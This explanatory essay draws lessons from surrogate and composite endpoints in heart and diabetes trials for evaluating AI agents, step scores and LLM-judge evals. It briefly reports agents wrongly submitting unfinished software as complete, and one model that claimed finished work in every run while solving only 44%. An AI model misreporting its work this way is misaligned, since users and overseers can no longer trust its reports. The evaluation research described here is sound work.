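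*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, shows how much a score can hide when each agent is scored on a different set of tasks. It tests whether agents can finish software that another agent has wrongly submitted as complete. The second agent gets the original request and the unfinished work, with no hint that anything is wrong. Each agent also attempts the same tasks from a clean start. The paper's conditional failure rate counts only the tasks an agent solved from a clean start, and gives the share of those it failed when it inherited the unfinished work.

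On 90 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, this rate was 63.4% for Qwen-3.8-Flash, 75.4% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 79.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. But the denominator differed for each agent, as Li and colleagues state. Qwen had solved 46 of the 90 tasks from a clean start, Gemini 65 and GLM 62, so Gemini's set may well have included harder tasks that Qwen couldn't solve. These rates alone therefore don't show that Qwen is better at taking over unfinished work.

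Li and colleagues also report success on all 90 tasks, where Qwen does lead, with 30.6% against 20.0% for Gemini and 15.4% for GLM. But the conditional rates are misleading about why. Among the tasks each had solved from a clean start, Qwen finished the equivalent of about 17 after inheriting unfinished work, and Gemini about 16. Nearly all of Qwen's lead over Gemini comes from tasks it had *failed* from a clean start, which the conditional failure rate leaves out. With another agent's work to build on, Qwen finished the equivalent of about 11 of the 44 tasks it had failed, while Gemini finished about 2 of its 25.

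## Heart-rhythm drugs: when an intermediate result improves and the outcome worsens

A trial can include everyone it randomised in its analysis and still mislead if it measures the wrong result. Most infertility trials, for example, report pregnancies but not births. Pregnancy is here a *surrogate endpoint*, an intermediate measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

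A developer who improves one step of an agent and assumes the whole agent has improved is also relying on a surrogate. In cardiology, the same kind of assumption led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed some patients.

### The trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the lower chambers of the heart. These often cause no symptoms, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites a fourfold higher death rate among patients with more than ten extra beats an hour. Some of these patients die suddenly when the heart's rhythm breaks down, so a drug that removed the extra beats seemed likely to prevent some of those deaths.

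Nobody had shown that rhythm drugs lower the long-term risk of sudden death, and Echt and colleagues cite eleven earlier reports that had failed to show it. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that, according to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989. US regulators had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them for harmless extra beats.

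The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration record gives a start date of June 1987 and a plan to randomise 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

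The trial had two phases. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the extra beats had gone. If one of the drugs worked, the patient went on to the second phase and received either that drug or a placebo at random. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

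| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). There was about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The trial's safety board saw these figures on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month.

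Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Someone who tracked only these problems and extra beats would have seen a clear reduction in extra beats and missed the increase in deaths.

Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that thousands of people died because of the mistake before anyone discovered it. The trial can't confirm that number, because many people took the drugs for conditions it didn't cover.

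### Only patients who responded entered the comparison

By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the trial's first phase, called a run-in, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded to a drug and gone on to the randomised phase. The rule was that only responders could continue, but Hallstrom, Bigger and colleagues report in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* that another 138 patients, whose extra beats a drug had only partly suppressed, entered a separate randomised substudy.

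The run-in didn't bias the comparison between drug and placebo, because randomisation came after it. A fertility trial can fairly randomise women on the day of transfer for the same reason. Selecting responders also tested the theory under the most favourable conditions. If removing extra beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in patients whose extra beats the drug had already removed.

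But the selection did make the death rates a poor guide to patients in general. In the placebo group, 3.9% of patients died within a year, according to *Baseline predictors of mortality in placebo-treated patients* (1991). Among everyone who enrolled, including those who died during the run-in or later on the drugs, the figure was 10.3%. Hallstrom and colleagues tried to subtract the deaths the drugs had caused, and estimated that 6.3% to 8.4% of enrolled patients would have died without them. The range is wide because the run-in had no placebo group. They got the lower figure by assuming that encainide and flecainide caused every death among patients taking them in the run-in, and the higher figure by assuming that the drugs caused none.

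In a companion paper, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but didn't enter the randomised phase. About 70% of them had dropped out because the drugs hadn't worked, had caused side effects, or both. Among the 318 patients, 8.5% died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of placebo patients, largely because they were older and had weaker hearts. When Wyse and colleagues matched them with similar placebo patients, they found no significant difference.

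Responding to the drugs was therefore partly a sign of better health. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor comparing responders with non-responders, as cancer researchers once did, would have concluded that the drugs worked.

The trial continued with moricizine under a new design, in which some patients received a placebo from the start of the run-in. The investigators stopped this part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they did so because too many patients on moricizine had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and because a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The original run-in had no placebo group to compare those early deaths with.

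### When a surrogate is valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The central one is that once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their outcome. For the heart drugs, this would mean:

P(death | suppression, treatment) = P(death | suppression)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. To check the central criterion, researchers can fit a model that predicts the outcome from both the surrogate and the treatment. If including the treatment improves the prediction even with the surrogate in the model, some of the treatment's effect doesn't pass through the surrogate.

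*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains a weakness in this check. Researchers measure the surrogate after treatment starts, so randomisation doesn't ensure that patients with the same surrogate result are alike in other ways. A strong heart, for example, might make both suppression and survival more likely.

The worst failure is the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate result have better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

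| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beats suppressed | 300 | 900 |
| Deaths among these patients | 6 (2%) | 63 (7%) |
| Extra beats not suppressed | 700 | 100 |
| Deaths among these patients | 42 (6%) | 11 (11%) |
| All deaths | 48 (4.8%) | 74 (7.4%) |

In both groups, patients whose extra beats are suppressed have a risk of death four percentage points lower than the others. Someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect 24 deaths on the drug (2% of 900 plus 6% of 100), half as many as on placebo. But the drug also adds five points to everyone's risk through an effect unrelated to extra beats. Even if suppression protects patients, suppressing the beats of 600 more people prevents only 24 deaths, while the added risk causes 50.

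Prentice's criterion would reveal the problem with this drug, because among patients with suppressed beats, 7% die on the drug and 2% die on placebo. But researchers can't apply the criterion until they know how many patients died on the drug, and the surrogate was meant to let them avoid waiting for those deaths.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give three explanations for the paradox. The treatment may have a harmful side effect, a third factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. In 1991, the CAST investigators still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

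### Predicting across trials

To use a surrogate in a new trial, researchers need to know whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) calls this trial-level surrogacy. It differs from patient-level surrogacy, where patients who do better on the surrogate also tend to have better outcomes.

Measuring trial-level surrogacy requires data from several randomised trials. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. A value of 1 means the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help, at least for straight-line predictions.

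Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer. One is complete response, which means that the surgeon finds no remaining tumour after the patient has received drugs before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the other patients' risk of later recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably keep more patients free of cancer (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

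One possible reason is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, those patients may eventually do as well as the others.

The other surrogate is survival without a recurrence, which researchers use in place of overall survival. In eight trials with 21,480 patients who had HER2-positive breast cancer, the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a death counts as an event in both measures.

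A good surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed or the patient died was once an excellent surrogate for overall survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 in ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues give this as an example of what can happen when more treatments become available after progression.

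Even a high R² doesn't rule out the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that if a treatment has only a small effect on the outcome, that effect can easily be harmful, even when effects on the surrogate and the outcome are closely correlated. Statisticians therefore also calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that makes a benefit in the outcome likely.

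### Step accuracy as a surrogate

For an AI agent, each test case corresponds to a patient and each change to the agent corresponds to a trial. In the invoice example, a wrong classification always leads to a wrong result, so classification and final success are closely linked on individual invoices. Even so, a change that improves classification may not improve the agent.

Suppose the current classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 invoices, and the tax step gets 95% of those right, or 760. A new classifier is right on 900, but it returns only a category, whereas the old one also passed on the invoice line it had relied on. Without that line, the tax step gets only 80% of the 900 right, or 720. End-to-end success falls from 76% to 72% even though classification accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

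To do better than the old agent, the new one needs a conditional accuracy above 0.95 × 800/900 = 84.4%. Reference-input accuracy might not reveal the problem, because the tax step will score exactly as well as before if testers supply the correct classification together with the invoice line, as the old classifier did.

An improvement at one step can also have little effect on the final result. If a reviewer already corrects most misclassified invoices, a better classifier mainly saves the reviewer work. Similarly, a better initial treatment may add little if doctors already successfully treat the patients who don't respond at first.

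In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners and other evidence, and found that gains in one part of a coding system often fail to improve the final result. For example, retrieval, the search for relevant code, helps only if the right file exists, the search finds it, the system puts it where the agent will see it, the file contains enough information, and the agent uses it. A retrieval score covers only some of these conditions. One common score, recall (the share of relevant files that the search finds), can reach 100% if the search returns every file.

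Retrieval still matters, because an agent that never receives a file can't use it in later steps. Better retrieval raises the limit on what the agent can achieve, but the agent may not reach that limit.

Jarmak also describes a much cruder surrogate, whether the model submits finished work. In a set of 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted finished work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

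Benchmarks can similarly mislead buyers who use them to choose between models. Two models may tie on an index that averages many benchmark scores, even though one is much better at writing code and the other at handling invoices. A buyer who only needs invoices processed couldn't tell from the index which one to choose.

Agent developers who have the correct final answers for a set of test cases can run the whole agent on those cases and measure end-to-end success directly. This is a big advantage over cardiologists, who had to wait for deaths to occur before they could measure a drug's effect on survival. The case for a surrogate measure is much stronger when the outcome depends on what real users do.

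### When evals can replace a live test

Companies often test changes to AI products in two ways. An offline evaluation, or *eval*, scores the system's outputs on a prepared set of tasks, often using another language model as the judge. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Evals are usually quicker, so teams want to know when they can skip the A/B test.

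In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, treats this as a question about surrogates. The paper proposes a rule that uses the eval result to decide whether to release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. The rule requires trial-level surrogacy, which means that across past changes, the effect on the eval has to predict the effect on users. Showing that the judge agrees with human graders isn't enough.

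Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other. Suppose changes affect users only through the quality that the eval measures, but higher quality makes users happier for half of the changes and less happy for the other half. Prentice's criterion can then hold in every A/B test, but the team still can't tell from a better eval score whether the next change will help.

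Suppose each change raises measured quality for half of users and improves the outcome by the same amount for the other half. Prentice's criterion fails in every test, but the average gain in measured quality exactly predicts the average gain in the outcome.

**Noise hides a good surrogate.** A team learns how well its eval predicts outcomes from past changes, but it has only noisy estimates of both effects. In Schultzberg's made-up example of a customer support agent, the true trial-level R² is 0.6. The true effects on the eval have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. For the effects on users, the real variance and the error are equal, so only 50% is real. The team would observe an R² of

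0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might wrongly abandon a useful eval. If the team knows how large the errors are, it can subtract their variance. Schultzberg simulated 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average, while the corrected one was only 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

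A biased judge is harder to deal with. Suppose the old version gives a good answer 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a real gain of two points. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either. It therefore passes

- 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55% of the old version's answers
- 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30% of the new version's answers

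so the improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the gain would look smaller (1.7 points) but would keep the right sign. One known cause of unequal accuracy is that language models tend to favour their own output. To check for this, people can grade a sample of answers from each version.

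Even a fairly good eval is enough to decide only some releases. In the support agent example, a team that accepts a 10% risk of releasing an unhelpful change would release only changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 points, and would drop those that lower it by at least 3.02 points. These thresholds decide 20% of changes, and the other 80% still need an A/B test.

The relationship between the eval and the outcome must also hold for the kind of change being tested. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change in which the eval doesn't predict the outcome within either kind (R² of zero), but R² is 0.81 when the two are pooled. This can happen when one kind tends to do better than the other on both the eval and the outcome. So an eval that seems to work when changes to an agent's prompt and changes to its underlying model are pooled might be useless for either kind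 alone.

A team that releases changes without A/B tests stops learning whether those changes help users. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random sample of them anyway.

Schultzberg tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the R² was only 0.023 even after correction for noise. Under the rule, a new headline had to score 134 points higher to be accepted without a test. The scale had 100 points, so every change went to an A/B test.

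This is a good example of the rule screening out a poor surrogate, but weak evidence against evals in general. The judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Schultzberg notes that an eval aimed at engagement might have done better.

### The case for surrogates

Waiting for the final outcome also has drawbacks. In the breast cancer trials where survival without a recurrence was a good surrogate, it took about six years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. Using the surrogate could therefore halve the length of a trial. Some surrogates also spare patients an invasive procedure. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of blood tests that could replace liver biopsies in studies of fatty liver disease.

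Early approvals based on surrogates have sometimes turned out well. US regulators approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec based on blood and bone marrow results, and later studies found that patients lived longer. They approved Jardiance because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, and two years later researchers found that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. But they also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain. Later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

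Blood pressure has strong support as an intermediate result. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They still say researchers need more evidence before relying on blood pressure to judge renal denervation, a procedure that lowers it by acting on nerves near the kidneys.

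Many surrogates in use lack such support. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, 52% of surrogates had a low trial-level correlation with overall survival (0.7 or less), and only 23% had a high one (0.85 or more).

One compromise is to act on the surrogate and check the outcome later. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response in breast cancer as grounds for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. An agent developer could likewise use step accuracy to find faults and choose which changes to try, then measure end-to-end success before releasing any of them.

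### What CONSORT-Surrogate asks authors to disclose

Readers can judge a surrogate only if a trial's authors disclose it and explain why they used it. In a sample of trials from 2005 and 2006, 109 had a surrogate as their main outcome, and only 37 of those discussed whether it was valid. Manyara and colleagues developed CONSORT-Surrogate to improve such reporting. It adds 11 items to CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials.

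The checklist asks authors to state in the abstract and the introduction that the main outcome is a surrogate, and to name the outcome it stands in for. It also asks them to explain why they used it and to give any evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and group of patients, or to say that there is none. Finally, they should explain whether they made the trial large enough to detect an effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit.

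When authors discuss their results, they should consider the surrogate's known validity and weigh the treatment's likely benefits against its risks. Since trials with surrogates tend to be smaller and shorter, they should also say whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms. They should describe any plans to confirm the result on the final outcome. If the trial measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, they should say how other researchers can get the data.

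Another item covers whether and how the researchers told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published trial that reported this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

Authors can meet the checklist without changing how they run a trial, because it covers only reporting. The remaining item applies when the main outcome combines a surrogate with other outcomes, such as deaths. Authors should then report the treatment's effect on each part separately.

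## Diabetes and heart-valve trials: what a combined score hides

A *composite endpoint* is an outcome that combines several others, such as "heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular causes", a common one in cardiology. In most trials that use a composite endpoint, a patient counts as having had the combined outcome as soon as any one of its components happens.

Researchers combine outcomes mainly to get more events. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) show why in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*. In 1986 about 13% of patients with a severe type of heart attack died in hospital, and a trial needed about 3,000 patients to detect a treatment that cut deaths by 30%. By 1993 better care had lowered the death rate to 6.3%, so the same trial would have needed about 6,300 patients. Detecting a 10% cut would have taken about 63,000. Counting strokes and further heart attacks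 along with deaths makes such trials feasible again.

A single combined outcome also reduces false alarms. If researchers test four independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and the treatment does nothing, they have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one "significant" result.

A composite can mislead because it usually weights every part equally and counts only each patient's first event. Dayan and colleagues imagine a trial with 91 patients in each group. In the control group, 49 patients go into hospital in the first 50 days. In the treated group, 49 patients die, all after day 100. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events over time, is 0.68 in favour of the treatment, because the treated patients go longer before their first event.

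### Three questions about a composite

Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*, recommend three questions that Montori and colleagues had proposed earlier.

The parts of a combined score may not be equally important to patients. In the DREAM trial, 11.6% of people taking the drug rosiglitazone developed diabetes or died, compared with 26.0% on placebo. The drug reduced diagnoses of diabetes but not deaths.

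When one part of a combined score happens much more often than the others, it can account for the whole difference between two groups. In *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, McCoy (2018) describes a trial in older patients with chest pain. Death, a heart attack or hospital admission occurred in 49% of patients who received only drugs and 19% of those who had an invasive procedure. Hospital admissions made up 76% of the events in the drug group, and McCoy attributes the whole difference to them.

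A combined score can hide differences in how a treatment affects each part. In the LIFE trial, the blood pressure drug losartan lowered the risk of death, heart attack or stroke by 13% compared with an older drug. Of the three outcomes, only stroke showed a statistically significant reduction, and US regulators limited the drug's label to strokes.

Some composites do well on all three. In the HOPE trial, 14.0% of patients on the drug ramipril had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, compared with 17.8% on placebo. The drug lowered the risk of each outcome by roughly 20% to 30%.

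The question about frequency may matter more than the number of parts. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, examined 38 composites from eight trials in kidney disease. For each one they calculated

log(hazard ratio for the composite) ÷ log(hazard ratio for a serious part)

where the serious part was kidney failure or cardiovascular death. A result of 1 means the treatment had the same effect on both, and a negative result means the effects went in opposite directions. Most results were close to 1 when the serious outcome made up 50% to 75% of events. When it made up less than 25%, the composite most often *understated* the effect on the serious outcome. The number of parts made no detectable difference.

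### Fewer heart attacks, more deaths

People with type 2 diabetes have more heart attacks and strokes if their blood glucose is high. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering blood glucose to a normal level would prevent heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk. Doctors aimed to bring glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose, below 6.0% in one group and to between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. The groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%, so the intensive treatment clearly improved this surrogate endpoint.

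The results after an average of 3.5 years were:

| | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (first of the next three events) | 6.9% | 7.2% | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Non-fatal stroke | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.50) |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
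| Death from any cause | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

About 50 fewer patients in the intensive group had a non-fatal heart attack, but about 40 more died from cardiovascular causes. The composite counts a heart attack that a patient survives the same as a death, so these differences largely cancelled out. Someone who saw only the composite would conclude that intensive treatment made little difference and might help slightly. Bellos and colleagues' ratio is log(0.90) ÷ log(1.35) = −0.35 for this trial. They found negative values rare in the kidney trials.

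The composite also left out deaths from other causes, and if a patient had a heart attack and later died of another, it counted only the first heart attack.

ACCORD's safety committee tracked deaths from any cause separately. In January 2008 it recommended stopping the intensive treatment 17 months early. By then 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years.

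The evidence of harm was not overwhelming. The confidence interval for deaths only just excludes 1, and Gerstein and colleagues didn't adjust for having tested many outcomes and subgroups. They also couldn't explain the extra deaths. But monitoring deaths was part of the committee's job from the start, so it hadn't picked them out of a long list after seeing the results.

### A heart-valve clip and how patients felt

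One response to ACCORD's problem is to rank the parts of a composite so that deaths come first. The TRILUMINATE trial did this. It tested a clip that reduces leakage through the tricuspid valve, which separates the two right-hand chambers of the heart. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* gives the ranking for the first year:

1. time to death or tricuspid valve surgery
2. number of hospital admissions for heart failure
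3. whether a quality-of-life score, from 0 to 100, rose by at least 15 points

The researchers compared each of the 175 patients assigned to the clip with each of the 175 control patients, which makes 30,625 pairs. Suppose that in one pair both patients are alive after a year and neither has had surgery. They are tied on the top-ranked outcome, so the researchers compare hospital admissions. Each patient has had one, so they are tied again. The clip patient's quality-of-life score has risen by 20 points and the control patient's by 5, so the clip wins. If the clip patient had been admitted twice, the clip would have lost, regardless of the quality-of-life scores.

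The *win ratio* is the number of wins divided by the number of losses. The clip had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, for a win ratio of 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.13). The trial had succeeded on its main outcome. The separate parts, from *Transcatheter Repair for Patients with Tricuspid Regurgitation* (2023), were:

| At one year | Clip | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Death or tricuspid valve surgery | 9.4% | 10.6% |
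| Heart failure admissions per patient per year | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quality of life up by at least 15 points | 49.7% | 26.4% |

The positive result came mainly from quality of life. Deaths and surgery were about equally common in both groups, and hospital admissions were slightly more common with the clip, though not significantly so. The statistical test was only for a difference in at least one part of the combined score, so a positive result did not imply that the clip prevented deaths. The published conclusion is only that the clip was safe, reduced leakage and was associated with better quality of life.

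It is harder to say how much of that improvement came from the clip itself. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary*, patients knew which treatment they had received, though the staff who gave them the questionnaire did not. Clip patients didn't do significantly better on a six-minute walking test. They also didn't reduce their use of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, and members of an FDA advisory panel found this unexpected. Still, the difference in quality of life was large, and the panel thought it plausible that less leakage would make people feel better.

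The results for admissions later improved. *Reframing tricuspid regurgitation in Europe* reports 0.19 admissions per patient per year with the clip and 0.26 without it at two years, among 572 patients. Deaths still didn't differ significantly.

Another two-year composite is much less impressive than it looks. *Tricuspid Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair at a Crossroads* reports that 77.6% of clip patients had avoided death, valve surgery and any further valve procedure, compared with 29.3% of control patients. Valve procedures drove the difference. Control patients could have the clip after one year, which probably accounts for most of those procedures. If so, the composite counts getting the tested treatment as a bad outcome.

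### Partial credit for an unusable slide deck

Developers of AI agents often combine results by averaging over steps. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam et al., 2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent searches the web and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has about 25 checks, such as whether a title is orange or a bullet point matches its source. The benchmark groups these checks into about six checkpoints, each covering one part of the work.

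Gill and colleagues report four scores. The table shows them for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which scored highest, and for GPT-5.5 working from screenshots and page text.

| Score | How it works | Comet | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | Share of tasks that pass every check | 2.7% | 0% |
| Successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints that pass every check | 35.4% | 21.8% |
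| Checkpoint fraction | Share of checks passed in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| Step fraction | Share of all the task's checks passed | 64.7% | 46.7% |

So the same agent's runs score either 70% or 2.7%, depending on the measure. Comet fully completed three tasks, all documents, and no other agent fully completed any. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but Gill and colleagues call it a visual mess that nobody could use.

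Averages can also exaggerate a failure by counting it many times. Comet failed 124 checks for particular elements in a file's structure, and 84 of those failures came from one kind of task, in which it hadn't built the slides as requested. These 84 failures had much the same cause, which matters when deciding what to fix.

The more serious problem is that easy steps can outweigh an upstream judgment. Suppose an agent handles refund claims in ten steps. It reads the claim, finds the order, decides whether the customer is entitled to a refund, writes a letter, and so on. Testers give it 100 valid claims. They mark each step after the decision by whether it correctly carries out what the agent decided, so a well-written refusal letter gets full marks even if the refusal was wrong. Here are three possible agents:

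- Agent A wrongly refuses all 100 claims and does the other nine steps perfectly.
- Agent B decides all 100 claims correctly but always writes the date in the wrong format.
- Agent C does everything right on 90 claims and everything wrong, including the decision, on the other 10.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean step score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Claims with every step right | 0 | 0 | 90 |
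| Claims wrongly refused | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The mean step score can't tell these agents apart, even though A never gives a customer the right answer and B always does.

### "Any step failed" is also a composite

The end-to-end success rate has a similar weakness if testers fail a case when any step is wrong, just as a patient has an event when any part of a composite happens. Agents A and B both score zero, so a badly formatted date counts the same as a wrongful refusal. The end-to-end rate shows that C often finishes without a mistake, which the mean step score hides. But a company that chose C over B for that reason would wrongly refuse 10 customers to avoid badly formatted dates.

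Defining success more narrowly helps. If a claim counts as right whenever the customer gets the correct decision, B scores 100%, C 90% and A zero. The testers then have to say which errors they are ignoring, and some of those may matter. For example, a wrong date could make a letter legally invalid.

A strict end-to-end rate is also sensitive to checkers' mistakes. Gill and colleagues compared 100 of their automatic verdicts with an expert's, and 82 agreed. If an automatic checker wrongly failed 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, flawless work with 25 checks would pass all of them only 28% of the time (0.95²⁵), while its mean step score would still be about 95%. The KNOWS checkers are probably better than this on good work, because they passed the human-made example solutions for every task. But the more checks a task has, the more a low success rate may be due to checker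 errors.

### Reporting the parts, weighting them or ranking them

The simplest remedy is a table of the parts, like the ones for ACCORD and TRILUMINATE. For an agent, it would show how many of all the cases that entered had each kind of error. A reader who cares mostly about wrongful refusals can then find that number directly. But a long table doesn't show which agent is better overall, and developers have many results to choose from when they write a headline.

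Severity weights produce a single score that reflects each step's importance. Suppose the refund decision counts for 91% of the score and each of the other nine steps for 1%. Agent A then scores 9%, B 99% and C 90%. This ordering seems right, but it depends on the weights, since B beats C only if the date format counts for less than 10% of the score.

People may also reasonably disagree about weights. Dayan and colleagues describe the SYNTAX trial, which compared bypass surgery with stents for blocked heart arteries. After a year, 12.4% of surgery patients had died or had a stroke, a heart attack or a repeat procedure, compared with 17.8% of stent patients. But stent patients had about a quarter as many strokes. Someone who fears a stroke much more than a repeat procedure might sensibly prefer stents. Testers should therefore fix their weights before they see the results, and show whether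 other plausible weights would change the ranking.

Ranking whole cases avoids the need for exact weights. In *Composite Endpoints*, Heagerty gives the example of *desirability of outcome ranking*, which puts each patient in an ordered category by their combination of benefits and harms. For the refund agent, the categories might be "everything right", "right decision with a minor error", "right decision but wrong amount" and "wrong decision". Testers can report how many cases are in each.

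The win ratio also uses a ranking, and testers who run two agents on the same cases can apply it case by case. But it can give a poor answer. Suppose testers compare B and C on each claim, looking first at the decision and then at the date. B wins the 10 claims that C wrongly refuses. Both agents decide the other 90 correctly, but C wins those because only its date is right. C therefore beats B by 90 to 10, a win ratio of 9, even though only C refuses valid claims. The ranking determines which error the testers look at first, but a win on dates counts as much as a win on decisions.

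The win ratio also ignores ties. Dayan and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs, of which the treatment wins three and loses two. The win ratio is 1.5, even though the treatment wins only one more pair than it loses. One alternative, the *win odds*, gives half of the ties to each side, which lowers the TRILUMINATE result from 1.48 to 1.28. Another, the *net treatment benefit*, is the share of all pairs won minus the share lost, which for TRILUMINATE is 12 percentage points.

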